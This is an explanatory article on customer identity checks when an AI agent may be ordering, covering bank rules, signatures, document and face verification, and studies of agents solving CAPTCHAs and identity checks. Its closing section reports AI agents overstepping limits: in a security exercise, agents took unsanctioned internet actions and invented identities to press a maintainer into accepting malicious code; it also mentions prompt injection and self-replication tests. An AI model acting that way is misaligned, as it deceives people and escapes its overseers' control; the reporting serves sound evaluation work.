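# Know-your-customer checks when the customer may be an AI agent

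## What a customer check establishes, and what an AI agent changes

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a business establishes who a customer is and what risk that customer poses. Banks run these checks because laws against money laundering and terrorist financing require them. Many other companies run lighter versions to prevent fraud or screen out buyers they don't want to supply. Most of the procedures assume that a person is filling in the form, whether in a branch or online.

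An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, such as finding a product, comparing prices and ordering it. Its principal is the person or organization it acts for. Its operator is the company or person that runs it, and may also be the principal. No one yet knows how much agents will buy. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that they could handle as much as $5 trillion of consumer spending by 2030. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, reports that visits to US shops from generative-AI services grew 4,700% in the year to July 2025, but from a tiny base, and most of those visitors were people researching a purchase. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry leaders told a conference that banks did not build their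 fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. How serious that is depends on what those controls establish.

### The stages of a check

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, provides the international template for customer checks. CFATF's *Recommendation 10* reproduces the FATF text, which requires a financial institution to identify the customer, verify the identity against reliable independent sources, find the people who own the customer if it is a company, learn what the relationship is for, and keep scrutinizing transactions. American rules cover the same steps in more detail.

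Before opening an account, a US bank must obtain the customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth, according to eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the online text of the federal rule. A company gives a place of business instead of a home address.

The bank then has a "reasonable time" after the account opens to verify what it collected. It can use documents, such as a passport for a person or articles of incorporation for a company. It can also compare the details with a credit bureau or public database, or check references with another bank. When the customer applies online, the bank may add a liveness check, which tests whether a face shown to a camera belongs to a living person who is present. The law requires a reasonable belief that the bank knows the customer's true identity, not certainty. The manual for US bank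 examiners, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, confirms that a bank need not establish the accuracy of every detail. It also encourages banks to look at more than one document, because many counterfeit and fraudulently obtained documents are in circulation.

Checking a company takes a further step, because a company can conceal the people behind it. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), guidance from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, defines a company's "beneficial owners" as each individual who owns 25% or more of it, directly or indirectly, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it, which makes between one and five people. Indirect holdings are added together. In FinCEN's example, a woman who holds 20% of the customer through one company and 16⅔% through another counts as an owner with 36⅔%, while two people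 with 16⅔% each do not count. The bank verifies that the people named are real. It may rely on the company representative's statement that they are the owners, without investigating, unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on that statement.

Until February 2026, a bank had to identify a company's owners again whenever the company opened another account. FinCEN then lifted that duty, and a bank now has to identify owners only when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the earlier information, or when its own risk procedures call for it. On November 17 the agency proposed writing this change into the rule, with comments due by January 19, 2027, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). Banks' own inquiries now matter more because the administration has eliminated most of the separate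 US requirement to report beneficial owners, as Sanneh (2026) notes in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*.

Sanctions screening compares the customer's name with lists of people and organizations that a government has barred from doing business. In the US, it is a separate legal duty from identification. The identification rule also requires checking lists of known or suspected terrorists, but FFIEC notes that no agency had designated such a list when the manual came out, so in practice the sanctions rules govern this screening. Screening depends on the stages before it, because a false name that resembles nobody on the list will pass.

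Monitoring is the stage that deals with day-to-day activity on the account, and it continues for as long as the account does. The bank forms a view of how the customer will use the account, watches for suspicious transactions, and updates its information where the risk warrants it.

### Who has to check

The American ownership rule covers banks, federally insured credit unions, mutual funds, securities brokers and dealers, and two kinds of commodities firm. In 2026 FinCEN and four banking regulators proposed extending customer identification requirements to issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency (FinCEN, *Proposed Rule to Implement GENIUS Act Customer Identification Program Requirements*, 2026).

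A company that sells machined parts must follow sanctions law, like any American business, but unlike a bank, it doesn't have to collect a customer's date of birth or trace a 25% shareholder. It checks customers because it is customary, for instance before letting a new buyer pay on 30-day terms, or because it chooses to. McMaster-Carr, an industrial supplier, chooses to let only approved customers connect their software to its catalog data, even though the same product information is public (*Product Information API*). Because there is no legal minimum and no examiner, one supplier may investigate a customer thoroughly before approving it, while another may require only a working email address.

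### An order for $4,200

Suppose an engineering firm needs forty custom brackets. Its purchasing manager gives an AI agent the drawings and a $5,000 spending limit. The agent, which a software company runs for the firm, compares suppliers and orders the brackets for $4,200 from one where the firm has had an account for two years. The firm is the principal, the software company is the operator, and the supplier is the service, meaning the business that must decide whether to accept the order.

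The firm is invented, but the arrangement is realistic. Sculpteo's *API services* let a customer's software upload 3D designs, check prices and order printed parts. Fractory, a custom manufacturer, is building a connection to the AI tools that engineers and buyers already use, and has opened a waiting list for it.

The agent in the example orders through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another without a web page. The agent sends the order as a few lines of structured text that give the account, design file, material, quantity and delivery address. The supplier's computer sends back a price, and a further message confirms the purchase. Each message typically carries an API key, a long secret string that identifies the account and works much like a password. Anyone with a copy of the key can order on the account, and the supplier has no face or mouse movements to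 check.

Four quite different senders could be behind an order in the firm's name:

| Who places the order | What reaches the supplier | The real principal |
|---|---|---|
| The purchasing manager, directly | A login to the firm's account, then clicks on the supplier's website | The firm |
| A declared agent, which tells the supplier that it is software | The order, the firm's account details and a statement that an agent sent it | The firm |
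| An undeclared agent, which does not | The login or API key that the manager would have used, and no mention of an agent | The firm |
| An agent with a false or stolen identity | The details of a firm that knows nothing of the order, or that does not exist | Someone the supplier cannot name |

An undeclared agent may be acting for a legitimate customer. The manager may have let an AI assistant use an open browser window, and the firm will pay the bill. Nor does a declaration rule out fraud, because a thief's agent can also declare itself. Whether an agent declares itself is independent of whether the identity is genuine, so a supplier that blocks every undeclared agent will turn away some good customers and still accept some impostors whose agents declare themselves.

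Software has always sent the messages an API receives, so asking whether the sender is software doesn't help a supplier there. The supplier might instead want to know whether an AI model made the choices in the order. A stock-control program that reorders brackets whenever fewer than twenty remain follows an instruction somebody wrote in advance, whereas an AI agent may choose the supplier, material and quantity itself. The two can send identical messages.

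### What the account check leaves open

If the supplier had vetted the engineering firm as carefully as a bank would, it would hold the firm's registered details, the names of any large shareholders and the name of one senior official. The file would not have to name the purchasing manager. The rule in eCFR requires a bank to look into the individuals with authority over a company's account only when the bank's risk assessment calls for it and the bank cannot verify the company by other means.

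The gap widens over time. The identification rule applies to a person who opens a new account, and FFIEC explains that it doesn't cover existing account holders as long as the bank reasonably believes it knows who they are. The firm could hand its ordering to an agent the day after the check, and the file would look the same. Monitoring would help little, since $4,200 of brackets is a normal purchase for an engineering firm. When the order is placed, the supplier has a valid key or a logged-in session, and Loosemore advises treating a session as "evidence of account control, not proof that a human performed the action."

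Bank rules already provide for people who act through somebody else. When an agent such as a lawyer opens an account for another person, FFIEC treats the person represented as the customer, and the bank must identify that person. The bank guidance in Better Regulation's *Customer and beneficial owner identification, verification and risk profiling* (2020) also applies due diligence to persons acting on a customer's behalf. In that guidance, "person" means a human being, a legal person such as a company, or a legal arrangement such as a trust, and an AI agent is none of these. The natural reading is that a bank should check the principal, and perhaps the operator, rather than the software, though the drafters were hardly thinking of AI agents.

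Using an agent does not make the firm any harder to identify, but the agent may later place orders that the firm never wanted, even when the account and the key are both genuine. An employee who exceeds a budget has usually made a decision that someone can ask about, whereas an agent may have misread the instruction or acted on a prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page or document to redirect an AI model that reads it.

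### Three questions that need separate answers

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) write in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that an outside party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific user, and that the user has granted the permissions needed for the action. For a supplier, this means checking whether an AI agent is placing the order, who is responsible for the order, and what the principal allowed the agent to do.

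A KYC check addresses responsibility by connecting the account to a firm that the supplier can bill, refuse or sue. The supplier can run a similar check on the operator. Contracts and courts, not the check, determine who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake.

A supplier needs other tools to determine whether an agent is acting. A declared agent can sign its requests, and the supplier can look up the signer in an agent registry, a list of approved agents and their public keys. If an agent is undeclared, the supplier has to infer its presence from behavior such as typing and scrolling. Even a correct inference is of limited use by itself. Loosemore points out that bot defenses can detect suspicious traffic but cannot determine whether a legitimate customer asked the software to act.

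Permission requires a mandate, which is a signed record of what the principal allowed an agent to buy and within what limits. South and colleagues consider a traveler who gives an agent credit card details and a budget for flights. They object that the limit then depends on the AI system behaving reliably and resisting attack. They would have the booking service store the card securely and enforce an explicit spending limit. In the bracket order, the $5,000 limit protects the firm against a confused agent only if a system outside the agent enforces it.

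Identifying a customer does not establish what that customer is allowed to do. Gordon reports that Zhuoqun Bian, the president of Ant Digital Technologies, told a forum in September 2026 that banks will need to ask who an agent is, whom it belongs to and who authorized it. A supplier could have satisfactory answers to all three questions and still accept an order for $6,200 from an agent with a $5,000 limit. A human at the keyboard may also lack authority, for example an intern who isn't allowed to spend anything. South and colleagues describe this distinction in the standard terms of computer security. Authentication confirms an identity, and authorization determines what that identity may do. They add auditability, the ability of all parties to inspect the records afterward and confirm that nobody has altered them.

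### How a digital signature works

Signed requests and mandates both rely on digital signatures. The signer's computer generates a pair of matching numbers, called keys, then keeps one secret and publishes the other. The signer can use the secret key to produce a signature for any message. Anyone with the public key can check that signature, but the public key does not help them produce new ones.

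In a toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the signer's public key is the pair of numbers 3 and 33, and the secret key is 7. A fixed public procedure first reduces the order to a short number called a digest. Say the order for $4,200 gives 4. To sign, the firm's computer raises 4 to the power of 7, which is 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The supplier receives the order and the signature, raises 16 to the power of 3, which is 4,096, and divides by 33 to get a remainder of 4. It also computes the digest of the order as it arrived. If that is 4 too, the signature is good. If somebody had changed $4,200 to $42,000 on the way, the digest would have been different, say 9, and the check would have failed.

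To forge a signature here, someone would have to work out the secret 7 from 3 and 33, which is easy once they notice that 33 is 3 times 11. Real RSA keys commonly use numbers of more than 600 digits, and nobody has a practical way to find their factors.

A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this message. It does not show whether a thief has copied the key. It also does not show whose key it is, so the supplier needs a trustworthy source for the public key. A copy of a signed order is as valid as the original, so a careful system includes the time and a one-off number in the message and rejects repeats. The software company's signature on the request shows who runs the agent. The engineering firm's signature on a statement that the agent may spend up to $5,000 on brackets shows that the firm agreed to it, provided that the secret key was held by someone entitled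 to commit the firm.

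## Checking documents and faces

A valid signature identifies a key, but someone still has to find out who holds it. A service that never meets its customers usually asks applicants to photograph an identity document and then their own face with a phone. Software then judges whether the document is genuine and whether the face belongs to the document's holder. When a company opens an account, these steps identify the person who signs up on its behalf, such as a director, and the service has to check the company itself by other means.

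The most detailed public rules come from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), also known as SP 800-63-4, apply to federal agencies, and private companies can choose to follow them. NIST separates validation, which establishes that a document is genuine and its details accurate, from verification, which establishes that the applicant is the person to whom the issuer gave it. A typical remote check has up to five steps:

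| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document capture | A live picture of the document | An image and the text on it | A physical document was probably in front of the camera |
| Authenticity tests | The image, the text and outside records | Accept, reject or refer to a reviewer | The document looks genuine and its details fit the records |
| Chip reading | Signed data from a passport's chip | A valid or invalid signature | The issuing country signed these details and this portrait |
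| Face match | The document's portrait and a selfie | A similarity score | The two pictures show the same person |
| Liveness check | The selfie or a short video | A score for "live" against "fake" | A living person was in front of the camera |

### From the document to the face

NIST requires the service to capture the document live during the session and to look for signs that a physical card is present rather than a picture of one. Conditions at home make this harder. Blur, uneven light and image compression can either reveal traces of tampering or hide them, according to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, a survey of research on forged identity documents (Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026).

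To test whether a document is authentic, software first works out from the image what type of document it is. It then compares the layout, lettering and security features with what that type should have, and looks for signs of alteration. If the document has a barcode or a machine-readable strip, the software must also compare the data there with the printed text. NIST sets loose limits for automated systems, which may accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. The limits go back to an earlier test of 12 systems by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

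The service then compares the applicant's details with an outside source, such as a state motor vehicle department's license records. This catches a convincing license for a person who doesn't exist, which may pass the image test but won't match any record. It may miss a forgery that uses a real person's details, which only the image test or the face match can then expose. NIST also requires a search of death records.

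A passport chip gives much stronger evidence than a photograph of the page. The applicant holds the passport against a phone, which uses short-range radio to read the holder's details, the portrait and the issuing country's digital signature. The service then checks the signature with the country's public key. This check reveals a changed name or a replaced portrait, however convincing the passport looks. NIST reserves its highest grade of evidence for documents with issuer-signed data, and its 10% limits do not apply to this kind of test.

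The signature does not show that the passport belongs to the person presenting it, because a stolen passport still has a valid chip. To guard against copied data, many chips also contain a secret key, which they use to answer a new challenge from the chip reader. Das and colleagues warn that relay attacks can still exploit a genuine chip, and that chip reading is unsuitable for many remote checks because it needs the right equipment. Ordinary American driver's licenses have no such chip.

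Face-matching software turns each picture into a list of numbers, measures how close the two lists are and accepts the pair if the score passes a cutoff. NIST allows at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons of different people and one false rejection in 100 comparisons of the same person. Performance for any demographic group may be at most 25% worse than for the whole population. If the overall false rejection rate is 0.6%, for example, no group's rate may exceed 0.75%. A face match is optional at NIST's lowest level of assurance, where the service may instead send a code to the applicant's confirmed address. The service may not use quiz questions about the applicant's past to verify identity at any level.

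A face match has to be accompanied by a liveness check, because a good photograph of the right person will match just as well as the person. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) divides liveness checks into passive ones, which analyze a picture or video after the phone has taken it, and active ones, which have the user blink or move their head. Passing a liveness check means that a living person was probably there, but identifying that person requires the face match. Neither check shows what the person understood or agreed to.

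### What the error rates mean for applicants

Testers describe a liveness check with two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it rejects as attacks. A stricter cutoff lowers APCER and raises BPCER, so a vendor can improve either number by letting the other get worse. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the value of both rates at the cutoff where they are equal. For a service mostly concerned with preventing fraud, the BPCER at the cutoff where APCER is 1% is more useful.

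Suppose 10,000 people apply for accounts, 20 of them are fraudulent, and the system accepts 5% of attacks and rejects 3% of genuine users. It stops 19 of the 20 fraudulent applicants but also turns away about 299 of the 9,980 honest ones. Fraud falls from 1 in 500 applicants to about 1 in 9,700 accepted accounts, but only 6% of the 318 people rejected are fraudulent. A failed check is therefore weak evidence against an individual, and the service needs another way to admit honest people. NIST requires a complaints procedure and recommends specially trained staff, called trusted referees, to help people who can't get through the automated process.

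False rejections also add up over the steps. If the document test wrongly rejected 10% of genuine documents and the face match 1% of genuine holders (both NIST's limits), and the liveness check rejected 3%, then about 1,355 of the 9,980 honest applicants would fail at least one step. That assumes the errors are independent. Dim lighting may cause the same person to fail all three steps, which would reduce the number of people rejected.

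The figure of one successful fraudster is probably optimistic, because a laboratory's attack success rate depends on which fakes it tried, and real attackers favor whatever works. An overall average could hide one kind of fake that succeeds half the time, so laboratories calculate APCER separately for each kind.

### Fakes shown to the camera and fakes inserted behind it

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing liveness checks against presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photograph or a mask. A laboratory presents each kind of fake repeatedly, tests genuine users as well, and reports how often the system gets each wrong. The standard sets no pass mark, but NIST requires systems for remote checks to accept fewer than 7% of impostor attacks in a test that conforms to it. This limit applies to the whole system, including the face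 match, so it is not directly comparable with the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), which covers the liveness check alone.

In an injection attack, false images enter the system in place of the camera's output. Liveness tests were not designed to detect this. Many of the signs a detector looks for are physical, such as the grid pattern of a photographed screen or the texture of paper. Das and colleagues explain that an injected document image may contain no such traces, because no physical fake was put in front of a camera. Conversely, confirming that the images came from the phone's own camera does not help if the camera is pointed at a mask. A good score against one kind of attack is therefore little evidence of protection against the other.

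Testing for injection also takes different skills because the tester has to examine the device and the connection as well as the picture. According to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, ISO set up a joint group from its biometrics and information security committees for this reason.

Europe already has a document on detecting biometric injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099. The European standards body CEN approved it in October 2024 for provisional application, for an initial three years (CEN, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, 2024). The scope in the Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), includes tests with genuine users, since a system that rejected everybody would stop every injection. It leaves fakes shown to a camera to ISO/IEC 30107 and doesn't evaluate a device's cryptographic protections. A vendor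 that cites only CEN/TS 18099 has therefore not shown that its product can detect a mask.

Commercial testing of injection attack detection is recent. The test laboratory iBeta began offering it in June 2026, as Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports, and ISO plans to publish an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, in 2027. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists it as a working draft.

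NIST also has separate requirements for injection. The service must use technical controls, such as virtual camera detection, to increase confidence that a real sensor produced the images, and it must analyze everything the applicant submits for signs of manipulation. NIST considers live capture and liveness checks useful, because an injected fake still has to pass them, but not sufficient. It sets no maximum error rate for injection, but the service must test its image analysis against available forgeries, record how many it missed, and give the figures on request to organizations that rely on the check.

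### How well the systems do in independent tests

The best public evidence on commercial products comes from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, a series of tests run by DHS. DHS anonymized the products and set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure.

Face matching did best. DHS tested 16 vendors' systems with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the systems met all the thresholds and five met all the goals.

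Document checks did far worse. For this part of the 2025 rally, DHS used genuine identity documents from Maryland and California and fraudulent ones supplied with the help of a laboratory in its investigations arm. Only one of the seven systems met at least the minimum on every measure, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Another rejected just 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones, above NIST's limit. A third rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of the fakes. Two states' documents are a narrow sample, and a product might do better with others. Still, a service that buys document checking without seeing test results could easily end up with a poor system.

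Liveness checks fell in between. DHS tested six active and twelve passive systems. Eight of the passive systems met the threshold for genuine users, but only one met the threshold for attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Half of the active systems met the threshold for attacks. One of them accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% that DHS allowed. A good product in 2025 could therefore achieve the rates in the example of 10,000 applicants, but most of the products in this test would have let more fraud through.

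Lighting strongly affects how often passive systems reject genuine users. Howard and colleagues, whose team includes a DHS scientist, took selfies of 634 volunteers with three smartphone models and ran them through nine commercial passive systems. The vendors had tuned their systems to reject 1% of genuine users. Under office lighting, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine systems kept rejections below 3% on every phone. When an app took the picture automatically, four systems stayed below 3%. In near-darkness only one did, and another system that had rejected nobody under office lighting rejected 66% of genuine iPhone users.

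The researchers estimated from these results that a typical system with a 1.4% rejection rate in the office would reject 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. Of the 9,980 honest applicants, it would reject about 140 in the office and 540 in low light. The effect of automation is less certain than that of low light, because the lighting in the automatic test was also warmer and came more from the front. The study tested only genuine users, so a system that did well in it might still be easy to fool.

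None of these tests isolates the effect of generative AI. For documents, the closest measurement is a benchmark that Das and colleagues ran themselves. They used AI editing to make 140 synthetic identity cards, printed them on plastic, and photographed each with four devices. They then mixed those 560 pictures with 136 pictures of genuine documents and had nine publicly available models and detectors tell them apart. None had seen the card designs before. Six of the nine results show the pattern:

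| Model or detector | Fakes accepted at the default cutoff | Genuine documents rejected at the default cutoff | Genuine documents rejected when only 1% of fakes get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, general-purpose | 24% | 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5, general-purpose | 37% | 6% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general-purpose | 31% | 3% | 100% |
| DINOv2, an image model tuned on documents | 27% | 38% | 97% |
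| Sunlight, a competition entry | 25% | 62% | 94% |
| EdgeDoc, a forgery detector | 31% | 76% | 98% |

The last column matters most to a service that wants to keep fakes out. Even the best result in that column would mean rejecting about 7,300 of the 9,980 honest applicants. The general-purpose models tended to accept everything, while the specialized detectors flagged even genuine documents as suspicious.

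There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact figures. Repeated pictures of one card are not independent, and every acceptance rate in the results equals a whole number of cards out of 140. GPT-5 and its smaller version, GPT-5 Mini, have identical scores on the fakes, which may be a copying error. Newer general-purpose models might also do better. The tests also used public models alone, whereas a commercial service would combine a detector with records, device checks and perhaps a chip.

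The DeepID challenge, held at a computer vision conference in 2025, tested how well detectors from 26 teams could spot altered identity documents, including ones with AI-altered portraits. It used the FantasyID set of altered mock documents and a private set of 20,000 real ones. Das and colleagues report that existing detectors had average error rates of 24% to 31% on altered text and 37% to 58% on swapped faces. Each rate is the mean of the false-positive and false-negative rates, so guessing would score 50%. The better teams lowered these error rates by building on the existing detectors and training them further. But no team's system reliably detected the most carefully blended changes to small text fields.

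Detectors do much better on forgeries like those they have trained on. In a study covered by the survey, Rocamora and colleagues adapted a detector to identity cards from four Latin American countries, using examples from just 50 people per country. Its equal error rate was 3.1%, but the only fakes were printed copies and pictures on screens. The gap between this rate and the results above probably reflects both unfamiliar designs and AI editing, but the studies can't show how much each contributes.

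Public test results don't show how well live selfie checks detect injected AI-generated faces, because DHS's liveness test used presentation attacks and DeepID used still images of documents. Standards bodies are only starting to address this gap. ISO's *Biometric deepfake attack detection* describes a planned standard for testing and reporting how well biometric systems detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of people.

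It is also unclear how much document fraud currently depends on generative AI. Das and colleagues cite an underground site that sold more than 10,000 "AI-generated" documents, at about $15 each, before its operator pleaded guilty. However, *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) concludes that such sites appear to rely mainly on ready-made templates and ordinary image editing, with some help from AI. AI tools also reproduce some scripts poorly. In 200 attempts at replacing text on identity documents, Das and colleagues got correct lettering in 98% of English fields but only 12% of Chinese and 6% of Bengali ones. A service should worry about good forgeries whatever software made them, and the DHS results suggest that many products already struggle to detect them.

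### When a real customer hands over to an agent

Even perfect detectors would stop only impostors. The engineering firm's purchasing manager could pass every step with a genuine passport, then give the account's API key to an AI agent. The agent would never have to attempt the sign-up, and nobody would have deceived the supplier.

The supplier could repeat the face check when an order arrives. It would hold the order for forty brackets and send a request to the manager's phone, showing the quantity, the $4,200 price and the delivery address. The manager would look into the camera, and software would compare the new selfie with the one from the sign-up. A pass would show that the same person was probably present for the check. Someone who had only stolen the API key could no longer order on the account. A credential proving that some human was involved would give the supplier less assurance,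 because it needs to know that the human is the manager.

Gervais (2026) argues in *What proof of human presence must mean* that biometric verification must link deliberate approval to specific actions. If a selfie unlocked the account for an hour, an agent that had misread its instructions could place the wrong order during that hour, and the manager would appear to have approved it. The phone could instead sign the exact order after the face check succeeds, and the supplier could refuse any order that differed from the signed one.

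Even then, the supplier learns only that the manager approved the order. The agent may have chosen the brackets, and the manager may have tapped "approve" without reading.

Frequent checks would also be a nuisance. One active system in the DHS test took 23 seconds per check and rejected 4.8% of genuine users. At those rates, a firm that placed 200 orders a year would spend about 77 minutes on face checks, and nine or ten would fail. Orders would also have to wait whenever the manager was on a plane. The supplier would have to keep the manager's facial data, for which NIST requires explicit consent and a published deletion policy. It makes more sense to require a face check only for orders that are unusual for the account, such as a first large purchase or a new delivery address.

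## Tests of whether AI models can pass identity checks

In the bracket order, a person opened the account and an agent used it afterward. An agent could also attempt the sign-up, with either its principal's real details or invented ones. Researchers have tested this since 2023, usually as one step in a larger task such as renting a server. Few scores exist for document and face checks. Most public results are for CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to admit only humans, and solving one doesn't establish who the visitor is.

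### Sign-ups within larger tasks

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of how close AI agents were to earning money, buying computing power and copying themselves without human help. Researchers at METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each the same 12 tasks. The tasks ranged from finding a password on a computer to obtaining a student's login details with a deceptive email. (The student had agreed to take part, and the staff intercepted the emails.) The agents completed the task in 9 of the 48 runs, and all nine successes were on four of the simpler tasks.

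The agents often failed to create accounts with services such as email providers, though none of the 12 tasks was a KYC check. For most tasks the researchers supplied working accounts so that they could test other skills. One agent tried to sign up with two web hosting companies, but it gave up at the first one's security check, then got stuck clicking the wrong part of the second one's page. Once, a staff member ended a browsing session because a CAPTCHA had appeared, so nobody knows whether the agent would have solved it.

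The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported much higher scores in December 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of AISI's 20 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet (self-replication). Those skills include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the KYC checks that control access to financial services. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across the 11 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

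AISI published no separate score for KYC checks, so these averages do not show how often models pass them. If a KYC check were one of 11 equally weighted tests, a model could fail it every time and still average 60% by scoring 66% on the other ten. AISI found that the leading models were better at the early stages of replication, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. This is weak evidence that sign-ups and purchases were among the easier parts.

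The tests were also simpler than real replication. AISI used simulated payment processors and cloud providers where it could, and it tested each skill separately. A model that fails these tests probably can't replicate, but one that passes may still fail in practice, because it would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If five steps each worked 60% of the time, and the agent had one try at each, the whole sequence would work about 8% of the time. An agent that could retry freely would do much better. AISI judged that real-world success was unlikely, but it had tested only models released by October 2025.

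### Puzzles meant to keep software out

Older CAPTCHAs no longer reliably stop agents. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 225 puzzles of 20 types. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, solved 40% of them, while humans solved 93%. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved 100% of one traditional type and 80% to 90% of a harder one. The later results cover only selected types, so the two studies aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is too large to come from the selection alone.

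Liu and colleagues then designed 27 new types of puzzle. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, in 31 seconds on average, while the best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. More reasoning helped little. Gemini 3 Flash solved 0.6% with minimal reasoning and 3.2% with the most. The gap is partly due to how the puzzles were chosen, because the researchers kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a pilot set and people solved more than 90%. Models of the same generation were therefore likely to do badly, and later ones may do much better.

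A website can also examine how a visitor solved the puzzle. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests models in a simulator with two settings. One checks only the answer, while the stricter one also requires clicks and drags consistent with somebody working the puzzle out. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90% across ten puzzle types when only the answer counted. On the eight types that had both settings, its score fell from 88% to 24% in the stricter one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score in the stricter setting, at 45%.

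That record lasted about four months. Song, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Closed Gates*, tested newer models on nine puzzle types under the stricter rule. They ran each model with four different agent programs, the software that passes the model pictures of the screen and carries out its clicks. The choice of program made an enormous difference:

| Model | Score with the worst program | Score with the best program |
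|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23% | 76% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 21% | 66% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's best score rose from 45% in the first study to 77% in the second, although the model was the same. A low score may therefore reflect clumsy software around a capable model. METR had warned in 2023 that its results put no upper limit on the risk from a model, because somebody else might build a better agent from it.

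Both simulators leave out much of what a real website does to detect software. A study from autumn 2025 tested AI agents on a deployed product, using Google's demonstration page for its reCAPTCHA v2 puzzles. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* gives success rates of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28% for GPT-5. GPT-5 often ran out of time because it reasoned for so long. With only 75 trials, apparently 25 per model, Claude's true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 77%, and its lead over Gemini may be chance. Roundtable sells tools for verifying humans, so it has an interest in showing that CAPTCHAs are weak.

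The agents in that test could try several puzzles per trial. Claude solved a single puzzle of the easiest kind 47% of the time and never solved one of the hardest kind. The number of attempts a website allows can matter as much as the difficulty of its puzzles.

*Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, covered more products. It ran browser agents 20 times each against widely used commercial defenses on the researchers' own test websites. Successes ranged from 0 to 20, often for reasons that had little to do with solving a puzzle. These samples are also small, so an agent that failed all 20 times could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%.

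A CAPTCHA on the bracket supplier's sign-up page would be a weak barrier to an impostor's agent, and it could also turn away an agent the engineering firm sent openly.

### What agents can do and what they will do

A model that could pass a check may refuse to try. In *Broken Gates*, Perplexity's Comet browser declined every trial, citing concerns about bypassing a login. Ousat and colleagues attribute this to a safety policy, so Comet's score of zero doesn't measure its ability. METR's staff overrode refusals to measure what the agents could do, so they got more cooperation than an ordinary user would have from the same models. In one run of the deceptive-email task, they overrode refusals ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions.

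In July 2026, AISI saw agents invent identities without being asked. The institute had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

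The test conditions made this more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. The public cannot use the models in that configuration. Some of the prompts were faulty and led an agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people. But in some runs the agents overstepped despite correct instructions.

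Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used.

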